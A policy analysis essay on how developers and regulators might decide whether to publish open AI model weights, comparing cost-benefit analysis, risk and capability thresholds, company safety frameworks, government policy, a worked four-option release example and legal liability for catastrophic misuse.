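Someone who has estimated a model's harms and benefits still needs a rule for deciding whether to publish its weights. They could weigh all the costs and benefits of each release, or refuse any release whose estimated risk exceeds a limit set in advance. They could also use the estimate once, to decide which abilities would be too dangerous, and from then on test only for those. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses all three, with examples from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Estimates for deliberate epidemics are uncertain by a factor of 100 or more, which creates a different problem for each rule.

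### Three ways to use the same estimate

Full cost-benefit analysis takes the most information, because the analyst must know how much harm the release adds, how much good it does and what safeguards would cost, all in one unit. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that set safety limits this way. The main exception is shipping. Its regulators used company revenue to measure benefit, worked out how much benefit aviation produces per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of the benefit of open weights, because the developer gives them away.

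In the scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and planning, Righetti's 90% credible interval is 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million a life, those deaths would cost $10 billion to $2.7 trillion a year. If release brought benefits of $100 billion a year, it would be an easy choice at the low end of that range and a reckless one at the high end. Using the mean gives a single answer, but that answer depends heavily on the least certain part of the range.

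A risk threshold requires less information at the time of the decision, because whoever sets the limit considers the benefits in advance and each later decision needs only an estimate of risk. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two limits like these, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

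Borrowing a limit from another industry would rule out most releases at this level of ability. British regulators of dangerous-goods transport consider a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people unacceptable, and some other regulators are much stricter. Righetti expects AI to raise the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths by 0.9 percentage points, which is 90 times the British limit. Under the British limit, a developer could release a model only if the model accounted for about 1% of that increase or less.

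When the estimate is very uncertain, the release decision depends on which number the developer compares with the limit. If the limit were 20,000 expected deaths a year, Righetti's median of 14,000 would be under it, but the mean of about 60,000 would be over it. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step so that nobody can steer the total. The period covered matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a weapon that took several years to build, even though the published weights would still be available.

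Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, because developers can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than they can estimate its risk. A risk model still helps to choose the threshold, but its uncertainty carries over into that choice. Righetti associates a ten-point rise in novices' laboratory success with 12,000 added deaths, or 1,200 per point if the relationship is linear. A regulator who accepts 1,000 added deaths a year should then set the threshold at a rise of about 0.8 points. The threshold should be about 8 points if Righetti's estimate is ten times too high, and about 0.08 points if it is ten times too low.

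A trial with about 100 people per group could probably detect a rise of 8 percentage points from a starting rate of 1%. Detecting a rise of 0.8 points would take more than 3,000 people per group, and the Active Site trial had about 76 per group. A regulator could therefore derive a threshold correctly and have no practical way to test whether a model exceeds it.

For these reasons Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. A company whose estimate is above the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, rather than automatically stop the release.

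### What companies and governments use

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition includes a severity but no probability. In practice, OpenAI relies on capability thresholds such as its High level in biology, which compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so that the baseline doesn't move with each new model.

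Google DeepMind's policy comes closer to expected cost. Its threshold is "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no number. Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower biological threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety policies against practices from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on whether they defined the most risk they would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several also measured their risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

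In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed minimum thresholds for stronger safeguards that would apply to every company. To show the need for them, they compared two new models that had attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied extra safeguards under its policy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Under the proposal, reliable success on this test would trigger stronger safeguards at both companies.

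The proposal also multiplies the expected harm from a model by a factor for how people access it. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access over the internet, lower for vetted users and possibly higher for open weights. The researchers assumed these values, and nobody has measured them.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues could only describe the form a threshold should take once better evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might be met if, at the 90th percentile of the results, AI at least doubled an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping with the practical stages that stop most people today. Naming the percentile in advance would settle which result to use when the range is wide.

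Britain's National Risk Register places each danger on a grid with five levels of impact and five of likelihood. For deliberate attacks, the likelihood covers two years. Righetti's worldwide estimate without AI is 0.15% a year, or about 0.3% over two years, which falls in the band from 0.2% to 1%. With AI help, the two-year figure is about 2.1%, in the next band up. Such wide bands suit uncertain estimates. But the top level of impact has no upper limit, so an attack that killed 10,000 people in Britain would get the same impact level as one that killed a million. The government uses the register to plan for emergencies, not to decide what companies may release.

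The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must define in advance the levels of risk they will accept. They must base these levels on measurable capabilities and may add risk estimates. The code covers both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that, for open models, it encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

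California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither definition includes a numerical probability. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of the developer's own safety policy, but its law sets no risk limit common to all developers.

### American policy on open weights

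In June 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). In August the White House told companies how this voluntary testing would work and exempted open-weight models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. Xinhua adds that an open model might face review later if its abilities jumped. In November a White House official said the administration's policy was "strong support" for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

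The exemption means that the releases nobody can reverse receive the least scrutiny beforehand. The government has much more power over closed models after release, because an order to a developer cannot disable weights that people have already downloaded. On 12 June, for example, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

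A House bill introduced in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of foreign ones (Global Times, 2026, *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*).

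Much of the concern in Washington is about who makes the models rather than what they can do. As of November, the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI but had not restricted Chinese models (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Two Republican committee chairs want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models.

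US policy may change in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies, though the form is still unclear.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices that cannot be undone, such as building on wild land. They showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain loss with its average, without accounting for information that waiting may bring, will choose the irreversible option too often. The planner can act on that information only if the choice is still open. Economists call the value of keeping it open the quasi-option value.

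The value of waiting for more information before release is zero if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, or if nothing they could learn would change the decision. It also depends on release being irreversible. A company that can withdraw a closed model may learn more by releasing it and watching how people use it.

Delaying a release also has downsides. If open models could save customers $24.8 billion a year, as Nagle and Yue estimate, holding all of them back for six months would forfeit up to $12.4 billion. If a patient dies because a medical tool arrived late, that loss is also irreversible. And because models improve quickly, one released six months late may already be out of date.

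A developer may also lose its users to a competitor without making anyone safer. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and he wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority.

### One decision with four options

Suppose a developer plans a model with the abilities in Righetti's scenario and expects better open models to replace it after two years. The developer can release the weights now, release a version trained on filtered data, wait six months before releasing the weights, or sell access and keep the weights private. The first input below comes from Righetti's estimate, and the others are invented.

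- Open models of this ability cause $440 billion of added harm a year on average. There is an 80% chance that the true figure is $50 billion and a 20% chance that it is $2 trillion.
- This release is responsible for 1% of that harm, because attackers already have models nearly as good.
- Publishing the weights brings $10 billion of benefits over the two years. Selling access brings $6 billion.
- Filtering removes half of the harm and $1 billion of the benefits.
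- Selling access causes 10% as much harm as publishing, because some attackers get past the safeguards.
- Waiting loses a quarter of the benefits and avoids a quarter of the harm. It has a 25% chance of revealing which harm figure is right.

Releasing now causes 0.01 × $440 billion × 2 = $8.8 billion of expected harm, for a net benefit of $1.2 billion.

Waiting has three possible results. There is a 20% chance (0.25 × 0.8) that the developer learns the harm is small and publishes, for a net benefit of $6.75 billion. There is a 5% chance that it learns the harm is large and keeps the weights private, for a net benefit of zero. In the remaining 75% of cases it learns nothing and publishes anyway, for $0.9 billion. The average is:

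0.20 × 6.75 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ $2.0 billion

| Option | Benefits | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $10.0 billion | $8.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Release with filtered training data | $9.0 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Wait six months | $7.1 billion | $5.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Sell access without weights | $6.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $5.1 billion |

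Selling access comes out best, with filtered release close behind. Waiting beats immediate release even though the developer will probably learn nothing, because it avoids a very large loss in the few cases where the developer does learn something. With no chance of learning anything, waiting would be worth only $0.9 billion, less than immediate release.

The developer can do slightly better by selling access for six months and then publishing only if the harm proves to be small, which gives a net benefit of about $5.6 billion.

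The answer depends on what share of the harm the developer attributes to its own release. The next table gives the net benefit in billions of dollars, assuming that a developer who waits will publish only if the expected benefit at that point exceeds the expected harm.

| Share of the harm | Release now | Filtered release | Wait six months | Sell access | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 5.9 | Release now |
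| 0.5% | 5.6 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 5.6 | Filtered release |
| 1% | 1.2 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 5.1 | Sell access |
| 5% | −34 | −13 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Sell access |

Immediate release is best below a share of about 0.23%, and selling access is better than filtered release above about 0.85%. Reasonable assumptions can easily put the share below the first threshold or above the second. If nine other developers each have a 50% chance of publishing an equivalent model, the share is about 0.2%. If slightly weaker open models are already public and the new one adds 500 deaths to Righetti's 12,000, the share is about 4%.

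The table keeps the benefits fixed. If close substitutes reduced the benefits in the same proportion as the harm, the ranking would stay the same. A developer who claims that its release hardly helps attackers should therefore explain why it helps everyone else so much more.

The calculation multiplies the total harm by the share, so an error in either has the same effect. Replacing the $440 billion with the $100 billion that Righetti gets from medians makes immediate and filtered release tie at $8.0 billion, well ahead of selling access at $5.8 billion. Even at $440 billion, filtered release beats selling access if filtering removes 60% of the harm instead of half, or if a closed model's safeguards let through more than about 16% of the harm.

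### Who should decide

A developer considering only its own interests would not do this calculation. If publishing the weights earned it an extra $1 billion and it bore none of the harm, it would publish at any share in the table. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, because the public bears the risk.

Regulators can also decide badly. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions now threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. A government that approves models could favour particular companies or control what people can use. This risk is a good reason to limit a regulator to a few severe dangers and make it publish its reasons, but the developer still isn't impartial.

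The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the antitrust exemption they want for cooperating on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. This would give someone other than the developer a say before release, although a fixed schedule could put pressure on the evaluators to approve.

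Legal liability could make developers take the harm into account without a regulator's approval. If courts made them pay for the damage their models caused, they would have a reason to estimate it properly. Liability for an epidemic faces two obstacles.

Victims usually have to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's product. If ten equivalent models are public, each developer can say that the attacker would have used another. Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let people harmed by a drug recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the victims could not tell whose pills had caused the injury. This approach would be difficult to apply to open weights, because free downloads have no sales to count and a criminal's deliberate act comes between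 the release and the harm.

The other obstacle is that no company could pay for the damage. Righetti estimates that the average epidemic would cost $21.9 trillion. A company with $500 billion in assets could cover about 2% of that, and bankruptcy would protect it from the rest. It would therefore have little financial reason to distinguish between an epidemic that killed 100,000 people and one that killed 10 million.

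Compulsory insurance would charge developers for part of the expected harm before they release a model. In the worked example, full cover would cost at least $4.4 billion a year. But insurers have no claims history for deliberate epidemics and could not pay for one. The American nuclear industry has a similar problem, which Congress addressed in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these cover about $16 billion, less than 0.1% of the cost of Righetti's average epidemic.

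The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A developer whose model helped with a failed attack would pay for some of the risk it had created, while it still had the money. To set the amount, however, a court would have to rely on the same uncertain estimates as the developer of how likely the attack was to succeed and how many people it might have killed.
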